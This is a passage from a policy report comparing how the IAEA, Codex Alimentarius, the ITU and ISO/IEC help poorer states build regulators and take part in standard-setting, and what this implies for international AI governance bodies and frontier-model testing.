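The missions probably helped, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the people FANR hired. Peer reviewers could compare FANR's plans with the IAEA's standards and point out gaps, but they could not do its licensing work. A state with FANR's budget might have built a decent regulator with far fewer missions. If a state had hosted 11 missions without that budget, it would presumably have received many recommendations and had few people to act on them.

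The Korean evaluations saved FANR a great deal of work, but even a sound evaluation of the design couldn't guarantee that a factory had made each part as the design required. FANR needed its own inspectors to check that. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts, including cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4. FANR had issued the construction licence only months before the first discoveries.

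The UAE has also trained its own people. FANR presents the Emirates Nuclear and Radiation Academy as central to this effort, according to GCC Business News' *FANR showcases UAE nuclear regulatory strength at IAEA Conference*. Cooperation with South Korea has continued too. Aletihad's *FANR strengthens strategic nuclear regulatory cooperation with Korean counterparts* (2026) reports that the two countries' authorities held their twelfth technical cooperation meeting in July 2026, seventeen years after FANR was founded.

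Two months earlier, on 17 May, a drone strike had damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, and the plant needed backup power from diesel generators, the IAEA (2026) told its Board. No newcomer's training plan in 2009 would have said much about such an attack. FANR's staff must handle problems that the Korean evaluations did not cover, and they can't wait for a consultant to arrive from Europe.

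There seems to be no public figure for the total cost of building FANR, but technical cooperation certainly accounts for little of what the UAE spends on nuclear safety today. The UAE still receives some help but is now mainly a donor. In 2024 it paid €586,560 into the Fund, while the agency spent €96,066 on national projects in the country.

### Bangladesh, Ghana and Nigeria

Bangladesh is building two Russian reactors at Rooppur under a contract worth about $12.65 billion, of which Russia is lending roughly 90 per cent. The two governments signed their agreement on the plant in November 2011, and an IAEA infrastructure mission visited the same month. Bangladesh passed a law to create a separate regulator in 2012. The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority opened in February 2013 and licensed construction of the first reactor in November 2017.

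Bangladesh chose its supplier more than a year before it had a separate regulator, the reverse of the order the Milestones Approach recommends. The UAE did only slightly better, since its regulator, FANR, was about three months old when the Korean consortium won the contract. Both regulators had several years before they had to decide on a construction licence, but it would have been very hard for either to reject the chosen design outright after its government had signed.

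Russia's nuclear regulator has helped Bangladesh's, much as South Korea's helped FANR. This is sensible, because nobody outside Russia knows the design better. But the Russian government also owns the supplier and provides the loan. The UAE had a similar difficulty with South Korea, whose government controls the company that leads the consortium, but the UAE could pay American and European organisations to check the work. Bangladesh has had advice from the IAEA and India, and probably had less money to hire reviewers of its own choosing.

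Ghana and Nigeria have had regulators for years without starting to build a power reactor. Ghana's Nuclear Regulatory Authority opened in 2016, taking over from a body inside the commission that promotes nuclear technology. Nigeria's has existed since 2001. More training for the regulator would not solve problems such as finding suitable finance, planning procurement and setting up a supply chain for components, which a Nigerian official told the IAEA are among his country's main challenges.

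The table shows the four countries' dates alongside their dealings with the technical cooperation programme in 2024. The sums cover all fields, including medicine and farming, but exclude the countries' share of regional projects.

| State | Regulator opened | Construction of first reactor licensed | Received for national projects, 2024 (€) | Paid into the Fund for 2024 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
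| United Arab Emirates | 2009 | 2012 | 96,066 | 586,560 |
| Bangladesh | 2013 | 2017 | 489,870 | 9,709 |
| Ghana | 2016 | — | 741,450 | 22,080 |
| Nigeria | 2001 | — | 666,420 | 383 |

Nigeria paid almost none of its €168,000 target share and still received help, which makes the programme fairly generous to poorer members. But the amounts are tiny compared with the cost of regulating a power plant. Even if Bangladesh had spent its whole allocation on its regulator, and nothing on hospitals or farms, it could have hired only perhaps two or three experienced foreign specialists for a year.

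Newcomer states can also learn from each other. Bismark Tyobeka, who chaired the Regulatory Cooperation Forum in 2021, said that the UAE's lessons were very useful to countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. Emirati officials remember which procedures they had to write first and where they got stuck, while a regulatory authority in France or the United States may have no staff who remember setting one up from nothing. But the UAE's most important decision was to hire experienced people, which a country with a much smaller budget can't easily do.

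### Training regulators for hospitals and for small reactors

Most states will never regulate a nuclear power plant, but nearly all have X-ray machines, and many have radiation sources in hospitals, factories or oil fields. The IAEA runs regulatory infrastructure development projects for the authorities that regulate them. For example, a course for new regulators in Accra ran from May to July 2024, much longer than the agency's usual one or two weeks. In February 2025, officials in Jamaica took a course on regulating radiotherapy, and the following month an advisory mission visited Colombia to examine its arrangements for the safety and security of radioactive material.

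The agency also offers software for keeping regulatory records, and it held a workshop for Caribbean states on staffing an independent regulator. This help is modest, but it suits a small authority better than advice on reactor physics. An official who knows which hospitals have radiation sources, and who last inspected them, can already prevent some accidents.

A recent programme tries to train regulators before a new type of reactor reaches their countries. In late 2025 the agency held a pilot school in Warsaw on regulating small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build partly in factories. Experts from 17 countries attended, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA opens global pilot school for regulating SMRs* (2025), and the agency plans to hold the school every year. At the time, only two such reactors were in commercial operation, one in China and one in Russia, although companies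 had announced more than 120 projects.

A government that waits to train its regulators until a company applies for a licence will be learning while the company presses for a decision. But people forget what they don't use, and some trainees may have changed jobs before their country orders a reactor. Many of the announced projects will probably never be built, and a course in 2025 can't cover whatever problems arise in the ones that are. The school may be most useful for teaching participants whom to call when an application arrives.

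### What counts of trainees leave out

In September 2024 the IAEA and its donors reviewed 12 years of work under two interregional projects for countries developing nuclear power. The projects had held 349 activities, including 140 training courses, 80 workshops, and 62 scientific visits and fellowships. By the end of the year 4,538 people had taken part, according to the agency. The projects had helped more than 60 countries, and donors had given over €14 million in money and services.

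Spread evenly, the training reached about 75 people per country over 12 years, or about six a year, and cost donors around €3,100 per person. The agency describes the participants as "industry professionals" and does not report how many worked for regulators. One of the officials it quotes is a safety expert at a Bulgarian power plant. Training him may well make the plant safer, but it doesn't help the inspectors who check his work.

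Even a precise count of regulatory staff would leave out most of what matters. The same person may attend several courses. A government may nominate whoever is due a trip abroad, or someone who leaves for a better-paid job with the operator soon after returning. Others may learn a great deal, but their authority may have no money for inspections, or a minister may overrule them. ICAO's audit results give some support to this concern, since average scores for staff qualifications rose much faster than scores for fixing safety problems.

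More useful measures would be how many trainees still work for the regulator five years later and which tasks it can then do without consultants. Follow-up IRRS missions provide some of this information, because they check what a regulator has done about earlier recommendations. A researcher could compare regulators that received much help with those that received little, but the regulators that invite missions and send people on courses may be the ones that already want to improve.

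Most of the available evaluations are internal or cover work other than building regulators. According to the IAEA, the Regulatory Cooperation Forum surveyed its own members on how effective its programme was. Another evaluation covered human health projects in Europe and Central Asia, and an EU statement welcomed its finding that several countries had treated more patients after installing modern radiotherapy equipment. Patients are fairly easy to count, but a regulator's success is often the absence of an accident, which makes it much harder to tell what €1 million of training has achieved.

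Donors know about this problem. In June 2026, the EU noted that the agency was trying to use verifiable indicators to judge its results and how well they last. For regulators, a good indicator would measure how well staff make decisions rather than how many attend. For example, outside experts could give an authority part of a past licence application with known faults and see which faults its staff find.

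### What carries over to AI

FANR took almost three years to license construction and more than ten to license operation, although it had money, experienced foreign staff and a design that another country had already reviewed. A government could probably start testing AI models sooner, as Britain did, because it doesn't have to wait for a power plant to be built. Reactor designs change slowly, so most of what FANR's staff learned in 2010 was still useful in 2020. But AI developers release new models several times a year, and a test that was difficult for one model may be useless for the next. An AI evaluator who took a two-week course and then went five years without practice would be badly out of date.

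The UAE and Bangladesh both learned a great deal from the regulator in their supplier's home country. Frontier AI has no real equivalent. The American centre no longer publishes its assessments, and outsiders know little about what the Chinese government tests. A country that wanted to use a home regulator's safety evaluation of an American or Chinese model, as FANR used the Korean evaluations, would currently have trouble obtaining one. Britain's published tests are the nearest substitute, although most of these models are developed elsewhere.

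South Korea also had a commercial reason to share its evaluations, because the UAE was paying for four reactors and would not have accepted them without a licence. Few governments have such leverage over an AI developer, because people can use a foreign model over the internet without their government buying or approving it. A large market such as the EU can threaten to restrict sales, but a developer might hardly notice if a small country did the same. Small countries could bargain together, or through an AI body that required evaluations to be shared before other members recognised a model as safe.

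The IAEA's condition that assisted projects follow safety standards could transfer more easily to AI. An AI body or its donors could require a government to meet security and testing rules in return for computing power or access to a model. The IAEA's experience in the 1990s suggests that they should also pay for someone to check compliance. Developing countries would probably object to broad conditions, as they do at the IAEA, so the rules would have to be closely tied to the risks of what was supplied.

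The UAE and Bangladesh had a strong domestic reason to build a regulator, because they were going to have reactors near their own people for sixty years or more. Ghana and Nigeria had a weaker reason, but their hospitals and industries already used radiation. A country without a frontier AI developer has no single project that forces it to create an authority able to examine frontier models, and it may reasonably prefer to spend the money on something else.

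Such a country may have more use for an AI counterpart to the small radiation safety authority. It would check how hospitals, banks and electricity companies use models made abroad, and whether they act on warnings about those models. Its staff would need to understand foreign evaluations and inspect local users, but they wouldn't need access to unreleased models or a large computing budget. Several months of training, like the course in Accra, could teach them much of what they need to know.

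## Codex and the ITU: paying for poorer states to take part

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, both help poorer countries take part in standards committees. Sending an official to a meeting costs much less than building a national regulator, which ICAO and the IAEA try to help countries do. At Codex, donors have paid for more than 2,300 places at meetings, but it is much harder to find a standard that changed as a result. Some members of national delegations work for companies that the standards affect.

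### The Codex Trust Fund

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) set up Codex in 1963. Its members are now 188 states and the EU. Specialist committees draft the standards, and the full Commission adopts them, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote, with one vote per state. A host country runs each committee's meetings and appoints its chair. The United States hosts the committee on veterinary drugs, Canada the one on labelling and Germany the one on nutrition. Developing countries can host committees too. India proposed a committee on spices in 2012, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), and became its host after the Commission agreed to create it.

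Codex standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) has used them as benchmarks since 1995, so a country with stricter rules may have to defend those rules in a trade dispute. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* that poorer countries often copy Codex texts word for word into national law. The wording therefore matters a great deal to countries that have few people to work on it.

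FAO and WHO started the Codex Trust Fund to help poorer states take part in Codex. At its launch, Just Food reported that the fund would help 120 developing countries send officials to Codex meetings. According to FAO, the organisers had already revised the eligibility rules to balance the sometimes conflicting wishes of donors and recipients. Countries moving from planned to market economies could also get support. The fund's second phase shifted the money from travel to projects inside each country, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*.

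| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2004–2015 | From January 2016, planned for 12 years |
| Main use of the money | Travel to meetings, and training | National or group projects lasting up to three years |
| Money | $40 million sought, $18 million received | $3.3 million a year needed |
| Reach | 2,359 participants at meetings, at least 1,100 in training | 43 projects in 62 countries |

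Fifteen states contributed the first phase's $18 million, according to Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*. That is about $5,200 for each person the fund sent to a meeting or trained, before any administrative costs. The 2,359 places, spread over 120 countries and 12 years, come to fewer than two a year for each country. Codex has around twenty active committees, so a country that relied on the fund would have missed most of their meetings.

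The second phase also depends entirely on donors. Its budget assumed that every eligible country would get help at least once in 12 years. Recent activities include a workshop in Zambia on Codex's online working tools and a course in Zanzibar on producing data for standards, both in July 2025. In March 2024, four members of Uzbekistan's national Codex committee visited their counterparts in Germany. These activities are small, but an official who attends a committee alone needs people at home who have read the papers and can say what the country wants.

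### From a seat to a changed standard

According to WHO (2025), evaluators examined the fund's first phase between June 2014 and February 2015 to help FAO, WHO and the member states decide what should follow it. The second phase moved away from travel, which suggests that the organisers had come to see attendance as insufficient. A proper evaluation of the fund would have to assess separately whether it brought more countries to the meetings, whether it led them to submit more comments and data, and whether standards changed because of what they said.

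Attendance is the easiest to check. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) counted delegations at 11 meetings of the nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019. Kenya attended all 11, and Ghana, Nigeria, Sudan and Zimbabwe attended ten each, more than Denmark or the United Kingdom. But 49 of the 134 members that took part came only once or twice, including Malawi, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. The count doesn't show who paid for each trip, so it can't show how much of Kenya's or Ghana's good attendance is due to the fund.

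The labelling committee has had less success in attracting the poorest countries. Boatwright and colleagues found that an average of 61 countries attended its meetings between 2016 and 2023, of which 29 were high-income and only three were low-income. When the committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about half for most groups, but not for civil society organisations. Travel costs had evidently kept some people away, and meeting online removed that obstacle for all countries.

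There is less evidence about comments. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits the fund's second phase with greater participation by low- and middle-income countries in proposing work, presenting national positions and submitting data, but this is the organisation's own judgement and comes without figures. The emphasis on data makes sense, because if only rich countries send measurements when Codex sets a limit for a contaminant in grain, it may choose one that their farmers can meet easily and others can't.

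Front-of-pack nutrition labelling shows that less wealthy countries can at least start work on a standard. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted the first discussion paper in 2016, and Costa Rica then chaired the working group with New Zealand. In the dispute that followed, countries did not divide neatly by wealth. Chile, Peru, South Africa and Canada took positions that Boatwright and colleagues class as favouring public health. Costa Rica, Paraguay, New Zealand and the EU took positions they class as commercial, for example that labels should show a food's good points as well as its bad ones. This is a reason not to treat "developing countries" as one side with one interest, though it does not establish that the Trust Fund changed the text.

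The same episode shows how easily a small delegation can miss a relevant discussion. The committee first took up the subject under the agenda title "Other Business and Future Work". A federation of consumer groups complained that many governments' nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda seemed to concern nutrition. A large delegation would probably have had a suitable expert there anyway, but a government that can afford to send only one expert has to choose that person based on the agenda.

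### The vote on ractopamine

Some farmers feed pigs and cattle ractopamine, a drug that helps them produce more muscle and less fat. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set a limit on how much of it could remain in meat. The EU and China banned its use and didn't want to import meat from animals that had eaten it. The EU and China together produced and ate most of the world's pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

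Codex takes its scientific advice on such drugs from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), whose members are independent scientists. They first estimate an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They then combine this with estimates of how much meat and offal people eat to calculate a safe limit for the drug in each type of tissue. JECFA assessed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010 (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*) and recommended limits that Codex could adopt.

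The EU's food safety agency challenged JECFA's data and methods in 2009, partly because an important study had involved only six human volunteers. China was concerned that its people eat more of the organs in which residues are higher. According to the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents American interests on the island, JECFA's experts saw no reason to change their recommendations. They agreed, however, that a separate limit for lung, which the original calculation had left out, might be needed if Chinese diets included a significant amount of it.

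China could raise this point because it had scientists who understood the calculation and knew what people in China ate. A country without toxicologists had little basis for choosing between JECFA and the European agency, and if its people ate unusual amounts of some other organ, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Codex could not reach consensus in 2010, so its chairperson convened 11 members to look for a compromise. They included the United States, China and the EU, but also Ghana and Tunisia (University of Reading reproduces the official account). They found none, and in 2011 members rejected a proposal to vote on the limits by 68 to 59. At the July 2012 session in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Delegates approved the secret ballot by 92 to 41, then agreed to vote on the limits by 68 to 64. They adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions,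 according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). The limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram, stricter than the American limits of 30 for beef and 50 for pork.

The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India, Russia and many African and Asian countries among the opponents. The ballot was secret, so outsiders can't check how any of them voted. The secrecy may have protected small countries from pressure by large trading partners, but it also prevents anyone from using this vote to measure whether poor states tended to win or lose.

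About forty of the 185 members Codex had at the time did not attend the session. The margin was two votes, so paying for a few more delegations to attend could have widened it or reversed the result. This is the best argument for funding attendance, but it also gives donors a motive to care about which members they fund.

### What followed, and what equal votes can correct

The EU and eight countries recorded reservations, and the EU kept its ban. The EU maintained in the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that there were too few data to rule out a health risk. The American delegation welcomed the result but thought votes should be rare exceptions to consensus. Taiwan, where American beef exporters had long wanted access, announced in August 2012 that it planned to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef. The timing suggests the standard may have helped,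 but Taiwan was also under direct American pressure.

EU officials then drafted proposals to change how Codex makes decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) suggested dropping work early when consensus looked impossible, suspending a contested draft at the last step, and perhaps requiring a large majority in any vote. It also called for more European experts in the bodies that assess risks and for earlier contact with countries outside the EU. A well-staffed government can do both of these without any rule change. In its adopted conclusions, published that October, the Council regretted that Codex had set the limits by a majority of just two votes (Council of the European Union, 2012).

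Requiring a larger majority would have protected the EU here, but it would also make it easier for a few large exporters or importers to block a standard that most members want. Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that majority voting may undermine the legitimacy of Codex and the universality of its standards. That concern is fair when the losing side includes most of the market. But a body that always waits for consensus gives its most stubborn member a veto, and the ractopamine limits had already been delayed for several years.

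Codex members argued for years over what should count in its decisions. The United States thought the opposition was mainly about consumers' worries rather than science. The EU replied that Codex should also consider ethical and other concerns. Codex didn't finish discussing draft guidance on the role of science until its 2023 session, according to USDA.

Equal votes gave small countries power over the ractopamine decision, because both sides needed their support. A government without a laboratory could also vote with the side whose scientists it trusted. But the vote came at the end of the process, so it could not give a country its own estimate of the risk or make up for data that nobody had collected. Nor could it make the EU admit meat produced with ractopamine. A small country that lost such a vote would find the result harder to ignore than the EU did, since it has fewer lawyers and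 less to offer in a trade negotiation.

JECFA's assessment did more than the votes to make up for unequal expertise, because every member could read it. But JECFA depends on its parent agencies and member states for money. In 2012 the United States and the EU jointly warned that Codex's expert committees needed more funding and raised the possibility of non-government sources. The companies that sell a drug also usually produce much of the data about it, and a similar panel for frontier AI would depend even more on company data.

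Expertise is also not always concentrated in rich countries. At the same 2012 session, the United States wanted an international standard for date paste because the product was traded internationally. Near Eastern countries insisted on a regional standard, arguing that the expertise was in their region, and they got it without a training programme.

### AI standards at the ITU

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Technical committees called study groups draft them. Member companies can submit proposals in their own names, which gives them a more direct role than they have at ICAO or the IAEA.

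The ITU approves many technical texts through a fast procedure. Once a study group considers a draft ready, members have four weeks to comment, and if nobody raises a substantive point, the draft becomes a Recommendation. For texts with policy or regulatory implications, the ITU uses a slower procedure and formally consults governments. Under the fast procedure, a government that hasn't read the draft has in effect accepted it, so it matters a great deal who classifies a text as technical.

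The ITU's programme for poorer members is called Bridging the Standardization Gap. It grew out of a resolution that member states adopted in 2004, and it covers both writing and applying standards. The ITU offers fellowships for travel to meetings and practical training in writing, presenting and negotiating proposals. Some study groups also have regional groups, in which African or Latin American countries, for example, can prepare joint positions.

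This training suits committee work better than a general course on telecommunications would. A delegate who knows how to submit a two-page amendment before the deadline can accomplish more than an expert who only speaks on the last day. As with the IAEA's courses, the number of people trained is a poor measure of success. A better measure would be how many proposals their countries then submit and how much of the wording ends up in approved texts. If a country submits nothing after five years of fellowships, its delegates are probably only observing.

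Chinese organisations are prominent in the ITU's AI work. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed research academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a working test system. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. Another new group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has wider support, including from the French and Korean governments, Huawei and the French company Thales.

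Concern about this influence goes back at least to December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked documents in which the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics feared that African, Middle Eastern and Asian governments would adopt the standards as policy, which would help Chinese firms sell equipment there. They also worried that the drafts took little account of privacy. Human rights lawyers, who could have raised privacy concerns, were mostly absent from the technical meetings.

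The Chinese companies have a reasonable defence. They worked on the technology, the ITU's rules allowed them to make proposals, and other members could have objected or written their own drafts. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained at a 2026 summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said the Chinese "have organized themselves". American and European governments have the means to contest a draft at the ITU, but their companies have often preferred to work in other standards organisations. Many African governments don't have that choice. They rely more on the ITU and have fewer engineers to read what it produces.

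The leaked proposals also don't show that a biased standard resulted. Only comparing the first drafts with the final texts could establish that, but the debate over facial recognition has mostly been about who made the proposals.

### The AI committee at ISO and IEC

The main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Neither is intergovernmental. Their members are national standards bodies, many of them private or only partly public, and each member has one vote.

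Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that SC 42 had 45 participating national members, which are expected to vote and contribute, and 25 observing members. The ITU's 2025 report gives 48 participating members, perhaps because they were counted at a different time. Either figure is high for such a specialised committee, and one of the 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed had never worked in a more diverse one. But interviewees said that members from richer countries bring far larger delegations and speak more. Members from the Global South often abstain from votes because they take less part in the work. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

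Time may be a bigger obstacle than travel. An interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. A grant for one trip does little to free up time, and Roberts and Ziosi recommend small grants that continue over time. They also report that when the process was opened to more people, some newcomers couldn't attend regularly and others reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed, which slowed work that already takes 18 to 36 months. Funding the same person for three years would probably cause fewer delays than funding three people for a year each.

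Several interviewees said that some large companies place experts in more than one country's national committee. A company can then influence several votes, although it has none of its own. However, interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from these committees.

### When company staff represent a country

Codex has much better records of the same practice because it publishes lists of delegates and their organisations. Industry representatives made up about 16 per cent of national delegates at the labelling committee between 2016 and 2023, and civil society representatives less than 1 per cent. Abbott had people in the delegations of 17 countries, Coca-Cola in 16 and Nestlé in ten. *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* reports that industry representatives, including both delegates and observers, made up more than 40 per cent of all participants at the nutrition committee's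 2019 meeting.

Some countries sent only industry representatives. Boatwright and colleagues name Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia as examples at the labelling committee. At the nutrition committee, figures from Silva and colleagues show entirely private-sector delegations from Mexico in 2011, Colombia in 2011 and 2014, and Sudan in 2018. A company representative may well follow a ministry's written instructions, but if the discussion takes an unexpected turn, nobody from the government is in the room to decide what the country should accept.

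A shortage of experts can explain only part of this. Germany has plenty of food scientists, yet private-sector representatives made up between 57 and 79 per cent of its delegation to the nutrition committee every year from 2009 to 2019. Industry was present in 30 of the 37 delegations that attended most regularly and almost completely absent from those that came once or twice. Countries with little capacity seem more likely to stay away than to send a company's staff, and many of the countries that do send company staff do so by choice. The American delegation to the 2012 Codex session had eight non-governmental advisers alongside 13 from the government.

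Industry staff pose a greater risk when nobody else in the delegation can check their advice. Germany's officials can consult government scientists before they accept a company's claim about baby formula, but a ministry with one overworked food inspector may have to take it on trust. *Embed Multisectoral Governance Mechanisms in the Pandemic Instrument for One Health Action* relays a related criticism, that countries unable to apply Codex standards often can't take part in writing them or chair committees. It suggests letting under-represented countries co-chair committees, with training and financial support.

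Governments would be more tempted to borrow a company's expert for frontier AI, since few employ anyone who has tested a frontier model. South Africa, Belgium and Sweden regularly attended the nutrition committee without any private-sector delegates, so governments can keep them out. A complete ban would deprive an AI committee of people who know how the models work. The committee could instead require a government official to lead and speak for every delegation, and publish each adviser's employer. Codex's lists already let researchers check this for its own delegates. A country without such an official could ask for a fellowship, or share a delegate with its neighbours, as some states do on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission.

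## Proposed AI bodies and who would sit on their committees

People who design international AI bodies have given more thought to which states should join than to who should write the technical rules. The best-known proposals would let advanced states, or their AI safety institutes, do much of the early drafting and offer other states help applying the rules. Since September 2026, two groups of political leaders have called for common testing standards, but neither has said who would write them. The United States, whose companies make more leading models than any other country's, said in February that it rejected global governance of AI altogether.

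### Starting with a small group

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions. One, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. They think a broad membership would bring in more perspectives but slow the work down. Urgent risks might therefore need a smaller group at first, either the states with frontier developers or a set of aligned states with relevant expertise. They accept that a smaller group would reach decisions more easily but might have trouble recruiting other countries later.

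The proposal deals with unequal expertise mainly when states apply a standard. An international standard would save a national regulator from working out for itself which safety rules it needs. The organisation could then give money and technical help to the states that adopted the standard, and perhaps access to AI technology or computing power. None of this would give those states more influence over the standard's content.

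States sometimes adopt rules they had little part in writing. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental group that sets standards against money laundering. Many countries that are not full members follow its standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. But FATF also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and some governments may comply mainly to stay off them.

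"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes four institutions, one of which is a scientific commission on frontier AI. It recommends broad geographic representation in the commission's main decision-making bodies and a predominance of scientists in its working groups. The same division might suit a standards body, with specialists drafting the standards and a wider membership deciding on them. However, the paper warns that broad representation could make it harder for the commission to handle difficult science and reach a meaningful consensus.

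### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization whose certification of states would work rather like ICAO's audits. It would develop standards with national regulators and companies, then certify each state whose laws met the standards and whose authorities could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate.

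The paper sketches what a certified state would have to license:

- models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that train models on that scale;
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

A state with no AI developers would have no models or companies to license, but it would still have to pass the licensing law and show that it could enforce it. It might well have a large data centre that foreign developers rent. The trade restrictions could be harder to enforce, because a customs officer can't see which AI model a foreign company used to design a product or run an online service. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

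They nevertheless expect developing countries to be able to take part at low cost, because the organisation would offer monitoring as a service. If a government asked, the organisation's staff would inspect AI companies in that government's territory and do most of the technical work, while the government kept the power to punish violations. The government could also borrow experts from the organisation to build its own regulator. Small states already share aviation inspectors in a similar way.

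This service would be most useful to a country with some AI companies and few people to regulate them. A country with no companies to inspect mainly needs to know whether it can trust certificates from the United States and China. The proposal is weaker for such a country because it leaves frontier developers to their home regulators, partly to stop international inspectors from learning and spreading technical secrets. The organisation would have to judge whether those regulators did their job well, possibly without seeing their most sensitive tests, so its auditors would need to be nearly as skilled as the regulators they audited.

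Trager and colleagues would put frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on the governing board. They suggest reserving some seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, as long as other states keep a voice. The board could elect the certification and monitoring staff for limited terms, with quotas so that every region is represented. They do not specify who would sit on the technical committees, but they note that a small number of private organisations have most of the expertise needed to write standards.

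Both papers predate the first AI safety institute. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write one, and Microsoft employees helped write the other. At the time, it would have been hard to find many people outside AI companies who had tested a frontier model.

### Three groups of safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how the new institutes could take on some of this work. It compares three groups. The smallest consists of the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety at a May 2024 summit. Another includes the United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories. The broadest is the existing ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42.

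The paper rates each group on how fast it could write and revise standards, how widely others would trust them, and how much technical expertise it has.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
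| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

The low rating for expertise applies to SC 42's members, which are national standards bodies, not government regulators. These bodies deal with everything from screws to software and seldom employ AI specialists. The paper's proposed remedy is for safety institutes to advise their countries' standards bodies, which would improve the committee's expertise without changing its membership.

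The Seoul group's high rating also needs qualification. In August 2024, only the EU and five of the group's ten countries had an institute or a similar body. Even now, only Britain and the United States appear to have tested frontier models repeatedly before release. Those two may be enough to write a good standard, but the other nine members would have trouble checking their work.

A small group might not be much faster either. The international network of institutes, which overlaps heavily with the Seoul group, took 20 months to finish its first guide to good practice, while SC 42 usually takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because it also ran several joint tests in that time and had not been asked to write formal standards. According to the paper, most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to write them.

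The medium rating for the American and Chinese group's legitimacy is the least convincing. The paper predicts that the two countries would negotiate behind closed doors, without most other governments, industry or civil society. The rating is based partly on the view that other countries would probably adopt whatever the two agreed. But adoption would show the two countries' influence, and a government with no say might resent their standard just as much as it would resent one from the Seoul group. An agreement between the two would still be valuable because their companies build most of the models that need testing.

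One of the suggested assignments is also odd. The paper cites NIST for the view that methods of interpreting models need more basic research before anyone can standardise them, yet it gives these methods as an example of what to assign to the group it rates lowest for expertise. Its reason is that such standards work only if many countries use them.

The three groups could also work in sequence. The Seoul signatories could draft a text and then submit it to SC 42, which would let specialists begin quickly and give other countries a vote. But the drafters would already have settled most of the technical choices, and a country without experts might not know how to change much of the text. The plan also relied on the signatories having largely the same aims, but the American centre has since acquired an official mandate to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

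### Assurance for the other 191 states

Some governments may care less about writing standards than about knowing whether a model is safe. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the UN should help them find out. He thinks the other 191 UN members should also have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from their tests. He points out that the UN has studied how countries receive and use AI but has no technical staff who can examine it at the companies that make it.

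Accascina proposes starting with a small evaluation unit built from existing UN resources, such as the UN's International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite developers to extend the agreements they already have with the UK and US governments to this unit. He thinks developers would have reason to accept because a UN evaluation would help them win trust in other markets and might spare them dozens of separate national arrangements.

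He takes the IAEA as his precedent. Countries without nuclear programmes receive assurance from an inspection system that none of them could have built alone. The agency was also founded in 1957 despite the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had seemed to rule it out four years earlier.

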